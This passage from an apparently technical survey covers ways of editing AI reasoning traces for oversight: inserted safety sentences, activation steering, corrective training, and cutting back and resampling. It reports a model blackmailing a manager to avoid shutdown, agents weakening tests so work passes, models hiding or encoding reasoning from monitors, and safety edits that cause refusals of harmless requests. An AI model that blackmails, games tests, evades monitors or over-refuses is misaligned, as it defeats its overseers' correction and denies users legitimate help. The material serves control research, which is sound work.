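| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

On Phi-4-Reasoning, the safety sentence prevented about 15 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests and caused about 33 extra refusals per 100 harmless ones. The other two methods either showed a similar pattern or had little effect.

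These side effects are far larger than in the other studies, probably because of the choice of harmless requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues used everyday instructions, mostly short requests to write, name or explain something. The models in the Princeton study already refused 6% to 45% of the harmless requests without any intervention, so many of those requests must have looked suspicious. A developer who tests an edit only on everyday tasks could easily miss these side effects.

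Ri and colleagues argue that the inserted text doesn't make the models weigh a request more carefully. A simple classifier given a model's internal values at the first token of the trace could predict fairly well whether the model would refuse. The researchers also cut traces at various points, sampled eight answers from each cut, and recorded the share of refusals $q$. Their measure of disagreement, the average of $4q(1-q)$, is 1 when half the answers from each cut are refusals and 0 when all agree. It was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the trace, about the value it would have if 95% of the answers from each cut agreed.

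Some traces swung between refusing and complying, but at least 71% of these swings had no significant effect on the answer. Inserted safety text mostly reduced the number of swings, including the few that significantly affected the answer. The text seems to work by giving the model a cautious opening to continue from, which would explain why it makes refusals more likely for both kinds of request.

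### Writing a step for an agent

An edit that produces a refusal has to change only one decision, because the refusal ends the task. But the invoicing agent still has a bug to fix after $s_4$. "Wait, think safely" doesn't indicate what it should do instead, and refusing to work on the invoices would be a failure.

SafeThink also assumes that the model is still capable of safe behaviour and that a short phrase is enough to trigger it. That is plausible for refusals, because developers train models to refuse. If a model pursued an aim of its own, it might have no trained response for the phrase to trigger, and the aim would remain after the edit. None of the results above measure how well an edit works in that case.

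The closest evidence for a more specific replacement comes from tests of whether models follow detailed instructions. *Thinking Intervention* had a second model pick out the requirements in a request and restate them at the start of the trace, for example as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas." R1-Qwen-32B then met every requirement in 77.1% of requests, up from 70.4%. Putting the same reminder in the prompt instead raised the share to 75.2%, so most of the gain came from restating the requirements, and placing them in the trace added only 1.9 percentage points.

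This suggests writing $s_4'$ as a specific requirement together with a next action. A reviewer who doesn't know the correct fix can still write, for instance, that the expected total has to stay as it is and that the agent should check where the rounding happens. The reviewer should also decide in advance how many edits to make. If the agent still returns to the test file after three edits, for example, blocking the action is probably safer than writing a fourth.

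### Changing activations instead of words

A developer with full access to a model can also change its activations, the internal values it computes for each token. The REACT method does this once per request. To prepare it, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues derived a direction $\delta$, a list of numbers, from 170 pairs of safe and unsafe traces, each pair for the same prompt. Adding $\delta$ to the activations makes safe continuations more likely.

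During a run, the model writes the first three tokens of its trace. A simple classifier $g$ then reads the activations $h$ and returns 1 if the request looks harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The program computes

$$\hat h = h + g(h)\,\alpha\,\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and the model writes everything else without further intervention. On an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of fully safe outputs on the 273 harmful requests rose from 29.1% to 82.1%. Refusals of everyday instructions stayed at about 5%. Without the classifier, which limits the edit to suspicious requests, they doubled to 10.7%.

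The edit usually changed the very next token from "I" to "the", so that a trace that would have begun "Okay, so I" began "Okay, so the" instead. To find out whether the new token or the changed activations mattered, the researchers tested each separately and let the model continue. The table gives the gain in fully safe outputs, in percentage points, on two sets of harmful requests:

| Change | StrongREJECT | SORRY-Bench-derived set |
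|---|---:|---:|
| Activations and next token | +50.7 | +27.3 |
| Next token only | +49.6 | +26.8 |
| Activations only, with the original next token | −0.2 | +0.7 |

The new token alone reproduced about 98% of the gain. In this model, someone who could edit only the text could have achieved nearly the same result by replacing one word. But no one would have picked "the" by reading the trace, because the word has no obvious connection with safety.

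Neutral openings had a large effect too. On StrongREJECT, 28% of outputs were fully safe with the model's usual opening, 64% when the researchers made the trace begin with "First,", and 78% when they made it begin with "First, let me think." Part of the benefit of an opening safety sentence may therefore come from replacing the model's usual first words, so a fair test needs a neutral sentence for comparison. Ghosal and colleagues found that neutral phrases failed, but they inserted the phrases after an unsafe step and used prompts designed to defeat safety training.

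The effect also depended heavily on timing. Adding the same direction at the same strength raised the share of safe outputs by 27 to 55 percentage points at any of the second to sixth tokens, but by only 8 to 12 points at the seventh to ninth. The large gains may also depend on weak safety training. Qwen3-8B already gave safe outputs about 80% of the time on the same requests, and edits at its first five tokens changed that share by between −4.8 and +5.9 points.

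A reviewer can't read and judge a list of numbers the way they can a word in a trace. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tries to make activation edits readable with a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models, one that describes an activation in words and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. After the description is changed, the second model rebuilds an activation from each version, and a program can add the difference between them to the reasoning model's activations. In principle, a person could use this to change something the reasoning model has computed but not written down.

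Vitenko's experiment was more limited and aimed to shorten reasoning rather than improve safety. It used 35 points in one mathematics trace where the model was about to question its work. A fixed template edited the description of each point, replacing the prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would continue. VERS averages the resulting differences into one direction and adds it at paragraph breaks in other traces.

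In a test, single edits just before a paragraph that began with "Wait" reduced the share of continuations that started with doubt from 96.5% to 74.2%. A random change of the same size reduced it only to 94.1%, so the content of the edited description mattered. With the averaged direction, Qwen3-1.7B used 45.8% fewer tokens on school mathematics and lost 0.8 points of accuracy. On competition problems, the method lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points at every model size up to 235 billion parameters, possibly because it also removed checks that the models needed.

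The descriptions aren't yet reliable enough for a safety reviewer. The rebuilt activations captured about 63% of the variation in the originals on web text and chats, but only 30% on reasoning traces. One description quoted a sentence that did not appear in the trace, although the trace contained something similar. A reviewer could therefore edit a thought that the describing model had made up.

### Training on corrected traces

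These edits must be repeated in every run. A developer could instead train the model on corrected traces so that it writes better steps on its own. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) do this with Intervened Preference Optimization (IPO) in *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*.

IPO builds on the findings that a few steps often settle whether a trace stays safe, and that signs of willingness to comply tend to come before unsafe text. It replaces a step that shows this willingness with one that raises the safety problem. It then pairs continuations with and without the correction, and trains the model to prefer the safer one. Simply rewarding safe traces hadn't worked well enough, because the model's own attempts were too similar for it to learn much from them.

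IPO reduced harmfulness by over 30% relative to other training methods. If another method left 10% of outputs harmful, a 30% relative reduction would leave 7%. The models also kept their performance on reasoning tasks, but that doesn't measure how often they refuse harmless requests. Ri and colleagues tested six other training methods and found that most of the gains came with more refusals. One of them, ThinkSafe, cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%.

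The main objection, which Lanham raised in 2022, is that a model trained toward approved reasoning may only learn to disguise its other reasoning. Similarly, Google's model mentioned its shortcuts less often after an accidental penalty on its reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models penalised for bad reasoning kept cheating while producing harmless-looking traces, and that models penalised for using particular strings began to encode their reasoning.

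IPO differs from a penalty on bad reasoning, and it made the model's responses safer as well as its traces, which is some evidence of a real change. But the easiest way for a model with a hidden aim to satisfy the training might still be to leave that aim out of the trace.

The harm doesn't require training in concealment. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) describes models that learned to control the persona of their reasoning, a plausibly harmless goal. They then disclosed less of their own accord, although side tasks that required a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor. The paper also cites evidence that models trained on traces from a more controllable model become more controllable themselves.

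Training can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards traces that carry more information about the model's output, without using any monitor's verdict. This made traces more revealing again in models with compressed reasoning and in models that had learned to evade monitors. On three safety benchmarks, it also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict. It is still unclear whether the improvement would survive further training or renewed pressure to evade monitors.

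A developer who wants to keep the original trace as evidence can limit edits to live runs. They would then have to keep the edited runs out of later training data and save each rejected step with its replacement, so reviewers can see what the model first wrote.

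## Cutting the trace back and sampling again

A reviewer who can't write a good $s_4'$ can delete $s_4$ and have the model resample from the steps before it. The reviewer then only has to recognise a bad step, but the model may generate the same idea again.

### The procedure

Write $B$ for the number of steps to remove after a flag and $Q$ for the number of retries allowed in a run. The procedure is as follows:

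1. The model writes its next step, or a longer passage, and pauses.
2. The reviewer accepts the new text or flags it. If they accept it, the model continues.
3. After a flag, the program deletes the last $B$ steps and uses up one retry.
4. The model writes again from the kept prefix, and the reviewer checks the new text in the same way.
5. If the reviewer flags a step when no retries are left, the program stops the model and falls back on another measure, such as blocking the action, asking a person, or giving the task to the trusted model.

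Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, tested a similar procedure on single tokens, with a small trained classifier as the reviewer. Their version has no fifth step, so the model continues unchecked once the retries run out. That is reasonable if a remaining mistake only spoils a test case, but with an untrusted model it would let through the bad plans that the model keeps producing when resampled.

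False alarms also use up retries. In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter code model wrote test cases for a Python function, and the program could cut the text back up to four times. When the program cut only if the classifier estimated a less than 10% chance that the text was still correct, the model produced 71.4% of the requested test cases correctly and without duplicates. It produced 67.6% with a 50% threshold, 66.0% without a classifier, and 66.3% when random scores replaced the classifier's. A safety reviewer can't simply copy the 10% threshold, because waiting for near certainty that a step is bad also lets more bad steps pass.

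### Rejecting bad text and selecting good text

In the simplest version, called rejection, the reviewer accepts any new step they don't flag. In selection, the model writes several candidates from the same prefix, and the program keeps one with a particular meaning, such as one that questions the plan.

Suppose that after $s_3$ the invoicing agent writes one of four kinds of step, with these invented probabilities:

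| Next step | Share of draws | Runs that end with a weakened test |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change the expected total | 50% | 90% |
| Weaken the test in some other way | 30% | 90% |
| Restate the error message | 10% | 70% |
| Fix the rounding | 10% | 20% |

Without intervention, 81% of runs end with a weakened test. A program that rejects the phrase "change the expected total" lowers this only to 72%, because the model often words the same plan differently. A reviewer who rejects every plan to weaken the test lowers it to 45%. Selecting a step that plans to fix the rounding lowers it to 20%, but the model has to write ten candidates on average to produce one. If the model never produces such a step at that point, someone has to write it.

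### How far to cut back

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that removing only the flagged step can fail when the reviewer is imperfect.

In the first, the reviewer's judgement is one step late. A model writes a string of zeros and ones, and ones are better. The reviewer's score reflects every digit except the newest, so it is the same whether the newest digit is a zero or a one. A program that uses the score only to accept or reject the newest digit does no better than a program with no reviewer. Similarly, someone who becomes suspicious of the invoicing agent only at $s_5$, where it plans to report the bug as fixed, would delete $s_5$ and leave the plan to change the test in the prefix.

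In the second, a small bias adds up. Suppose a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the only rule is to avoid *c*. The reviewer rejects every *c* but scores strings that end in *a* 10% too high. The model should write *a* half the time, but writes it with probability $1.1/2.1$, or about 52.4%. Over 10,000 letters, this gives about 5,238 *a*'s instead of 5,000, nearly five standard deviations too many. A reviewer with a slight preference for cautious-sounding steps could distort a long trace in the same way, although each decision would seem reasonable.

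Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy, VGB, sometimes deletes the newest step even after accepting it. It moves randomly between partial texts by adding or deleting a step, with probabilities that depend on the model and the reviewer's scores. If it runs long enough, it produces finished texts in the right proportions even when the scores along the way are somewhat wrong. It did better than simpler methods on tasks such as matching brackets and writing Python test cases. But it has to keep rewriting text that was fine, a serious drawback for an agent with a long trace.

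A fixed, deeper cut is simpler. Botta and colleagues trained a small model to write sequences of brackets that close in the right order, then collected unusual beginnings from which it had made a mistake on the next token. They removed some tokens from each beginning and let the model continue:

| Tokens removed | Correct completions |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33.1% |
| 1 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 43.8% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
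| 8 | 79.0% |

They suggest that the unusual beginnings caused many of the mistakes, so a longer cut helped by removing more of the unusual text. With four retries, cuts of six tokens and a trained classifier to decide when to cut, the model completed 92.1% correctly. But longer cuts didn't help on the test cases, where cuts of ten tokens gave 62.2% and cuts of four gave 63.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

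In a reasoning trace, the cut should reach back at least past the point where the model commits to its answer. The probes from Scalena and colleagues also worked on kinds of reasoning task absent from their training data, so a developer might use them to set $B$. Without such a signal, the program could start with a short cut and go further back after each failure. For the invoicing agent, it would resample from $s_3$ first, then from $s_2$, and finally from the bare prompt. Each longer cut discards more useful work.

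### Leaving a note about the discarded passage

After a cut, the model has no record of what went wrong, so it may repeat the same mistake, as Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Search, Fail, Recover*. They trained small models to solve puzzles step by step and to return to an earlier step when a line of reasoning failed. They describe three modes for this return. In reset mode, the program deletes everything after the earlier step. In preserve mode, the model's own message about going back stays in the text. In traced mode, the program deletes the failed steps but adds a short note.

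The note gives the reason for the failure, the first step of the failed line of reasoning, and the step that broke a rule. For a Sudoku puzzle, the reason might be that the model filled two cells at once. Models trained with notes solved clearly more four-by-four Sudoku puzzles than models trained without them. The best model trained with notes solved 82% of a mixed-difficulty set, compared with 65% for a model trained only on correct solutions, although that gap also includes the benefit of training on failures.

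Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found that deleting a failed attempt without a note worked better. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers to competition mathematics problems, 80 from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b. Another model marked the attempts that the reasoning model had begun and then abandoned. The researchers cut each trace off after its first or last failed attempt, and either kept the attempt, replaced it with a short summary, or deleted it. They then generated eight continuations from each version. The table gives the share that reached the right answer:

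| Model and attempt | Kept | Summarised | Deleted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1, first | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Keeping the failed attempt gave the lowest accuracy in every row, even though the model had already abandoned it. This is a good reason to delete a bad passage instead of adding an objection after it. Summarizing the attempt instead of deleting it lowered accuracy by only one or two points in three of the four rows, but lost most of the benefit in the other.

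The two studies probably disagree about notes because their tasks and training differed. Beresnev and colleagues' models had learned to use notes, and an exact checker supplied the contents. In Sudoku, knowing that a particular move failed also eliminates a possibility. Feng and colleagues' models had no special training with the summaries, and a summary of a misguided approach to a mathematics problem may mainly draw the model's attention back to that approach. Neither result comes from a model with a bad plan, and Beresnev and colleagues caution that theirs may not carry over to tasks without an exact checker.

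Discarded reasoning can also be useful. *ARBOR* (2026) found that models returned to an abandoned line of reasoning in between 20% and 70% of cases, depending on the task. They usually reached the answer anyway, by returning or by another route, so abandoning a line too early mostly led to extra tokens. Deleting a useful passage might have a similar effect.

A note also reveals to an untrusted model what the reviewer objects to. If the invoicing agent reads that the reviewer rejected a change to the expected total, it might try a one-cent tolerance next. A safer note would keep the useful facts and leave out the rejected plan. After a cut back to $s_2$, for example, the note could include the fact that two other reports use the function.

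### How many cuts it takes to remove an idea

*Thought Branches* measured how often a deleted idea comes back in a scenario where the model's own plan is harmful. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Alex learns from its inbox that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the manager in charge, is having an affair. It is 4:53 p.m., and only Johnson can stop the wipe. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

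The researchers used four open reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Nemotron model based on Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. A language model sorted the resulting responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its role, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over someone, making a plan, or expressing a wish to survive.

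They then measured each sentence's resilience, the number of rounds of resampling that its content survives. The program deletes the sentence, has the model continue, and searches the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the deleted one. If the similarity is above a threshold, the content has survived, so the program cuts the text at that sentence and resamples again. It stops counting when a continuation contains nothing similar enough.

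Suppose the invoicing agent replaces $s_4$ with a sensible remark about rounding, but three steps later writes that it would be simpler to update the test. The program cuts the trace there and samples again. If the new continuation never mentions changing the test, $s_4$ has a resilience of one, because the idea came back once. Checking only the sentence that directly replaced $s_4$ would have missed this.

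In all four models, statements about survival had the lowest resilience, at about one to four rounds. They also had very little effect on the outcome. The researchers measured this effect with a modified version of counterfactual importance that counts only continuations in which the idea never reappears. Survival statements scored about 0.001 to 0.003, compared with 0.007 for a step that raises a risk from 20% to 25%.

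Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle and threaten to expose his affair, were harder to remove, and their absence had a larger effect. The ordinary measure did not show this difference. It gave all types of sentence similar scores because the model could bring a deleted idea back later in the trace.

This affects what a reviewer should flag. "My primary goal is survival" is the most alarming kind of sentence in these traces, and also the easiest to remove. A reviewer who deleted it and resampled would see it stop appearing after a few tries and might think the danger had passed, even though the plan to threaten Kyle remained. The researchers don't treat the sentence's easy removal as proof that self-preservation plays no part, since a model's internal motives may not match its text.

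The result for planning sentences needs some caution too. The measure counts only runs in which the model never again writes anything like a blackmail plan, and those runs are unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever the reason. It may therefore partly select continuations that were already unlikely to end that way. It shows how different the outcome is when the plan does not reappear, but a reviewer who keeps cutting may not always be able to keep the plan out.

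### On-policy and off-policy sentences

The same study compared ways of adding a discouraging thought to a trace. The researchers used the blackmail scenario and another in which the model might expose private information by reporting someone. Each added sentence expressed an alternative, a consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause, or a question about the current approach.

They wrote some of the off-policy sentences by hand and took the others from different models' traces or from the same model's other traces. Sentences from the same model's other traces still count as off-policy because they came from a different context. For the on-policy version, the model wrote a batch of possible next sentences at the chosen point, and the program selected those closest to the wanted meaning, as the selection step did in the invoicing example.

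Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or reporting. On-policy sentences had larger and more consistent effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The researchers first added sentences at the five most influential points in each trace, and found a similar pattern when they added them at random points.

The immediate effects differed much less. For the blackmail scenario, this is how the model responded in the text right after the added sentence:

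| Source of the sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Changed plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

Off-policy sentences changed the plan nearly as often as on-policy ones but hardly affected the final behaviour, so many of the changes probably didn't last. March 2026 slides for *Thought Branches* attribute the weak effects to error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites text that doesn't fit its reasoning.

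The new plan can also be worse than the old one. In one example, the model is considering that only Kyle can start the wipe. The researchers add a handwritten question, "But wait, is this really the right approach?", and the model moves on to how Kyle's affair makes him vulnerable. In an on-policy example, the model speculates that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and the selected sentence is "However, that's speculative." The model then considers writing to the board about the business risks of shutting it down. Unlike the handwritten question, which could apply to almost any plan, the selected sentence is an objection to the specific idea before it.

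Sentences that an automated agent composed using the model's own token probabilities still worked less well than resampled ones, so high probability alone doesn't explain the advantage of resampling. Part of the advantage may come from where the method can be used. Resampling can find a sentence that expresses doubt about the plan only if the model sometimes produces one at that point, and such a model may already be easier to steer away from the plan.

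The pattern was also weaker in mathematics, where handwritten sentences changed the model's plan 64.7% of the time and resampled ones 55.1%, perhaps because a mathematical correction depends less on context. Fixing a program may be closer to mathematics than to deciding whether to threaten someone, so the blackmail result may not apply to the invoicing agent.

### Biases that no single cut removes

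Some bad reasoning has no planning sentence to delete. To study this, the researchers took a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and gave it multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 problems where the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each problem, they took one trace in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it.

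They then removed the hint from the prompt. For each $i$, they copied the first $i$ sentences of the trace into the model's reasoning and generated 100 continuations. As they copied more sentences, the model chose the hinted answer more often. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have shifted many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often begins a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

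A reviewer who cuts such a trace in the middle keeps the bias that has built up in the prefix. Cutting back to the start doesn't solve the problem either, because the hint is still in the prompt and can influence the new reasoning. Removing the hint and starting again would work, but the reviewer has to know that the hint caused the problem, and the hint doesn't appear in the trace.

The researchers found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B evaluated résumés that differed only in the candidate's name. Across eight résumés, differences in which sentences appeared in the traces accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between candidates with stereotypically Black female and White male names. Individual sentences had modest effects. On one résumé, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points, though a reviewer would have little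 reason to flag it.

Biased text can also influence other models. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* copied the hinted traces into two smaller models that never saw the hint:

| Model continuing the trace | Hinted answer, no sentences copied | Hinted answer, whole trace copied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original 14-billion-parameter model | 30.3% | 99.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.7% | 92.5% |
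| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.6% | 77.1% |

With duplicates removed from the original data, the first row covers 28 questions and the others 36. Qwen3-1.7B didn't follow some of the misleading traces, but it also didn't follow some correct ones, depending on which answer it was already more likely to give, so this wasn't a sign that it had detected the bias. If a weaker trusted model takes over the task as a fallback, it should start from the original prompt and not from the untrusted model's prefix.

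### When resampling did not help

A 2026 comparison of three ways to edit a trace reached nearly the opposite conclusion about resampling. The first method replaced listed phrases with prepared text. The second cut the trace back to just before a listed phrase and had the model write again until the phrase was gone, with up to ten attempts. The third inserted the prepared text at random points, on average about once every tenth of the trace, without checking what the model had written.

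One of the five settings was a blackmail scenario with DeepSeek-R1, where the listed words included "leverage" and "pressure". Another tested reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and the program looked for words such as "cheat" and for references to a file with the expected outputs. Random insertion worked best in most settings. Replacing the listed phrases worked best only on reward hacking, perhaps because those phrases were better signs of misbehavior. Resampling was ineffective in all five settings, no matter how many interventions the program could make.

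The ranking was similar when the researchers also added an optimised instruction to the prompt, such as one asking the model to think about what is ethically right. Random insertion still improved on the instruction alone. In the blackmail setting, it worked about equally well whether the insertions were 3% or 12% of the trace apart. But the comparison measured only whether the behaviour changed, not how much random insertion harms ordinary work by interrupting runs where nothing is wrong.

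The two studies probably conflict because they resampled for different things. *Thought Branches* kept sentences with a wanted meaning, while the 2026 comparison accepted anything that avoided the listed phrases. In the invoicing example, 20% of runs ended with a weakened test under the first method and 72% under the second. The comparison's records support this explanation, since the phrase usually disappeared within one or two attempts but the model went on to do the same thing in different words. Ghosal and colleagues' safety phrase also did better than plain resampling.

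Rejection can still work if the reviewer has a better criterion than a list of phrases. The gate from Xiong, Liu and colleagues, which judged whether the model could still reach the right answer, improved accuracy by rejection alone. The resilience test also used rejection, but it compared meanings and kept checking the rest of the trace. So the weakness is probably more in rejecting particular words than in rejection itself.

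This doesn't explain why inserted text worked so well in the comparison and so poorly in *Thought Branches*. Repetition may be part of the reason, since a model can ignore or overwrite one added sentence, but the random method keeps adding more. The content may also matter. The comparison used text written for each setting, while many of the handwritten sentences in *Thought Branches* were general questions or doubts that the model could resolve in favour of its plan.

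To tell these explanations apart, researchers could run the same model on the same blackmail prompt in five ways: rejecting listed phrases, rejecting any sentence with the same meaning as those phrases, selecting sentences that object to the plan, inserting one prepared objection, and inserting that objection repeatedly. If rejecting by meaning worked nearly as well as selection, developers could concentrate on better detection. If only selection and repeated insertion worked, the reviewer would have to reject bad sentences and also steer the reasoning in a better direction.

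## How the model responds to a changed trace

Suppose the reviewer has replaced $s_4$ with $s_4'$, the sentence about rounding once, after the addition. The invoicing agent continues from there and may respond in several ways:

| Response | What the agent does next | What the developer can count |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the edit | Works on the rounding and finishes the fix | Runs that end with the test unchanged and the bug fixed |
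| Ignores it | Carries on planning to change the test | Runs whose next steps match those without the edit |
| Undoes it | Starts on the rounding, then returns to changing the test | Runs that change course and later change back |
| Loses its way | Repeats itself, drifts to another problem or breaks off | Extra failures and extra tokens compared with untouched runs |
| Notices it | Remarks that a sentence is odd or not its own | Such remarks in edited runs, compared with unedited ones |

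An agent can notice an edit and still respond in any of the other four ways. It may also seem to follow an edit when it would have fixed the rounding anyway. The developer therefore needs comparison runs in which the program cuts the trace at the same point and inserts nothing.

The text that follows an edit can also be misleading about what the model will do. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give a correct final answer even when an injected error has corrupted the written reasoning. This helps when the inserted text is wrong, but a model might also repeat an inserted safety sentence in its trace and then act as if it weren't there. The developer should therefore judge the edit by the model's action.

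### Recovering from a misleading passage

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) studied how well models that learned to reason alone cope with outside text in their traces. They tested 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their first measure, recoverability, is how often a model still reaches the right answer after a misleading passage interrupts its correct reasoning.

They took a question $x$ that the model could solve and kept the first part of its trace, $r_{\text{own}}$. They then added $r_{\text{ins}}$, the first fifth of the same model's trace for a different question, after the words "Wait. Let me think". The model continued from the combined text:

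$$(r', a') \sim M(\cdot \mid x, r_{\text{own}}, r_{\text{ins}}).$$

If the model continues the inserted passage, it solves the wrong problem. The model recovers if its answer $a'$ is correct for $x$. Li and Goyal inserted the passage at five points, from the start of the trace to 80% of the way through.

Recoverability averaged 74.9% on 200 mathematics questions that every model had solved in all eight undisturbed attempts. In coding, where they tested 14 of the models, it averaged 59.1%. Here are six of the models on mathematics:

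| Model | Average benchmark score, undisturbed | Recoverability | Passage at the start | Passage at 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0% | 71.8% | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 91.0% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 88.5% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

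The model that was best at mathematics had the second-worst recoverability, and one of the smallest models had the best. In coding, the three models with the highest benchmark scores recovered less than half the time. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's benchmark scores how it will handle an edited trace.

Interruptions at the start did the most damage, although models usually restate the question there. Li and Goyal suspected that the restatement keeps the later reasoning on the right problem. When they preserved the first paragraph of the original trace, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery from interruptions at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5%. Average recoverability rose for 12 of the 15 models, though some recovered less often from late interruptions. A reviewer who cuts most of a trace should probably still keep the paragraph that restates the task.

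Training also affects recoverability. Li and Goyal trained small models on traces from three teacher models with similar benchmark scores. All the traces reached correct answers, but the models trained on AM-Thinking-32B's traces recovered less often than the others. Reinforcement learning then closed the gap. Li and Goyal suggest it did so by exposing a model to its own failed traces and rewarding it for recovering. The developer would therefore have to repeat the test after each round of training.

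High recoverability can both help and hinder editing as a safety measure. It may help a model complete its task after a clumsy edit, but a model that reliably returns to its original reasoning might also return to a bad plan after a good edit. The test can't show whether it would, because the inserted passage is irrelevant to the question and the model is right to abandon it. An edit such as $s_4'$ is directly relevant to the task, and the agent should follow it.

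### Building on correct guidance

Li and Goyal's second measure, guidability, is how often a model solves a problem it can't reliably solve alone when given the beginning of another model's correct reasoning. They chose questions that the model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They started the model's trace with the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a trace from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) and let it continue.

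The mathematics test covered only ten models, because the other five could already solve nearly all the questions. On the questions that were hard for all ten, no model scored above 9.2%. Scores were higher on each model's own set of hard questions, at 19.7% to 35.0%, but an average of 18.6% of the guiding passages for those questions already contained the correct answer. Sometimes a model read the correct answer, rejected it and reached a wrong one.

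The coding scores were higher, reaching 47.3% on the shared questions, but long guiding passages apparently supplied most of what the models needed to answer. When Li and Goyal made the models answer immediately after such a passage, most did at least as well as when they continued reasoning.

On problems that the models always solved alone, they still succeeded 98.1% to 99.7% of the time when they continued from a guide model's opening, so unfamiliar text was not the main obstacle. But the guide's reasoning rarely enabled them to do anything they couldn't do alone.

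These guides were stronger than the models they guided, whereas a trusted reviewer is usually weaker than the model it oversees. The low scores are less discouraging than they look, because the reviewer of the invoicing agent doesn't have to teach it to solve a harder problem. The agent can already fix the rounding, so the reviewer only has to get it to choose that option. The test on solvable problems, where scores were near-perfect, is closer to this situation, but the models in it had no competing plan to give up.

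Smaller models can also leave a wrong path without finding a right one. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) covers four open models not specially trained as reasoning models. Inserted expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths, but the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when they had the location of the error. An edit that only casts doubt on $s_4$ might therefore stop the shortcut without producing a fix.

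### Doubt after an edit

Most safety edits are much shorter than Li and Goyal's inserted passages. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested shorter changes on nine open models. They took traces that had led to correct answers, cut each one at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, and changed the text there in one of seven ways. Most of these changes altered only the latest step. The model continued eight times from each changed trace, and they counted the model as robust on a problem if at least five continuations were correct.

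Most of the models stayed close to 100% accuracy on mathematics, science and logic. The smallest model did worst, and early changes lowered accuracy more than late ones. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B were right more than 99% of the time even after five false steps with some of their own reasoning in between.

QwQ-32B recovered only 79.7% of the time in Li and Goyal's test. The amount of inserted text probably explains much of the difference, since one false step is easier to recover from than a fifth of a trace about another problem. The scoring here is also more forgiving, because a model that gets three of eight continuations wrong still counts as robust. That failure rate would be a serious problem for safety.

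Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt. In unedited traces, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after noise or errors and returned to normal within about five sentences. In one example, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine, and the model wrote "Wait, no" and went back to the problem statement. But it also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, checked the step and accepted it. A developer who counts every "Wait" as a rejected edit would therefore underestimate how often the model accepts an edit.

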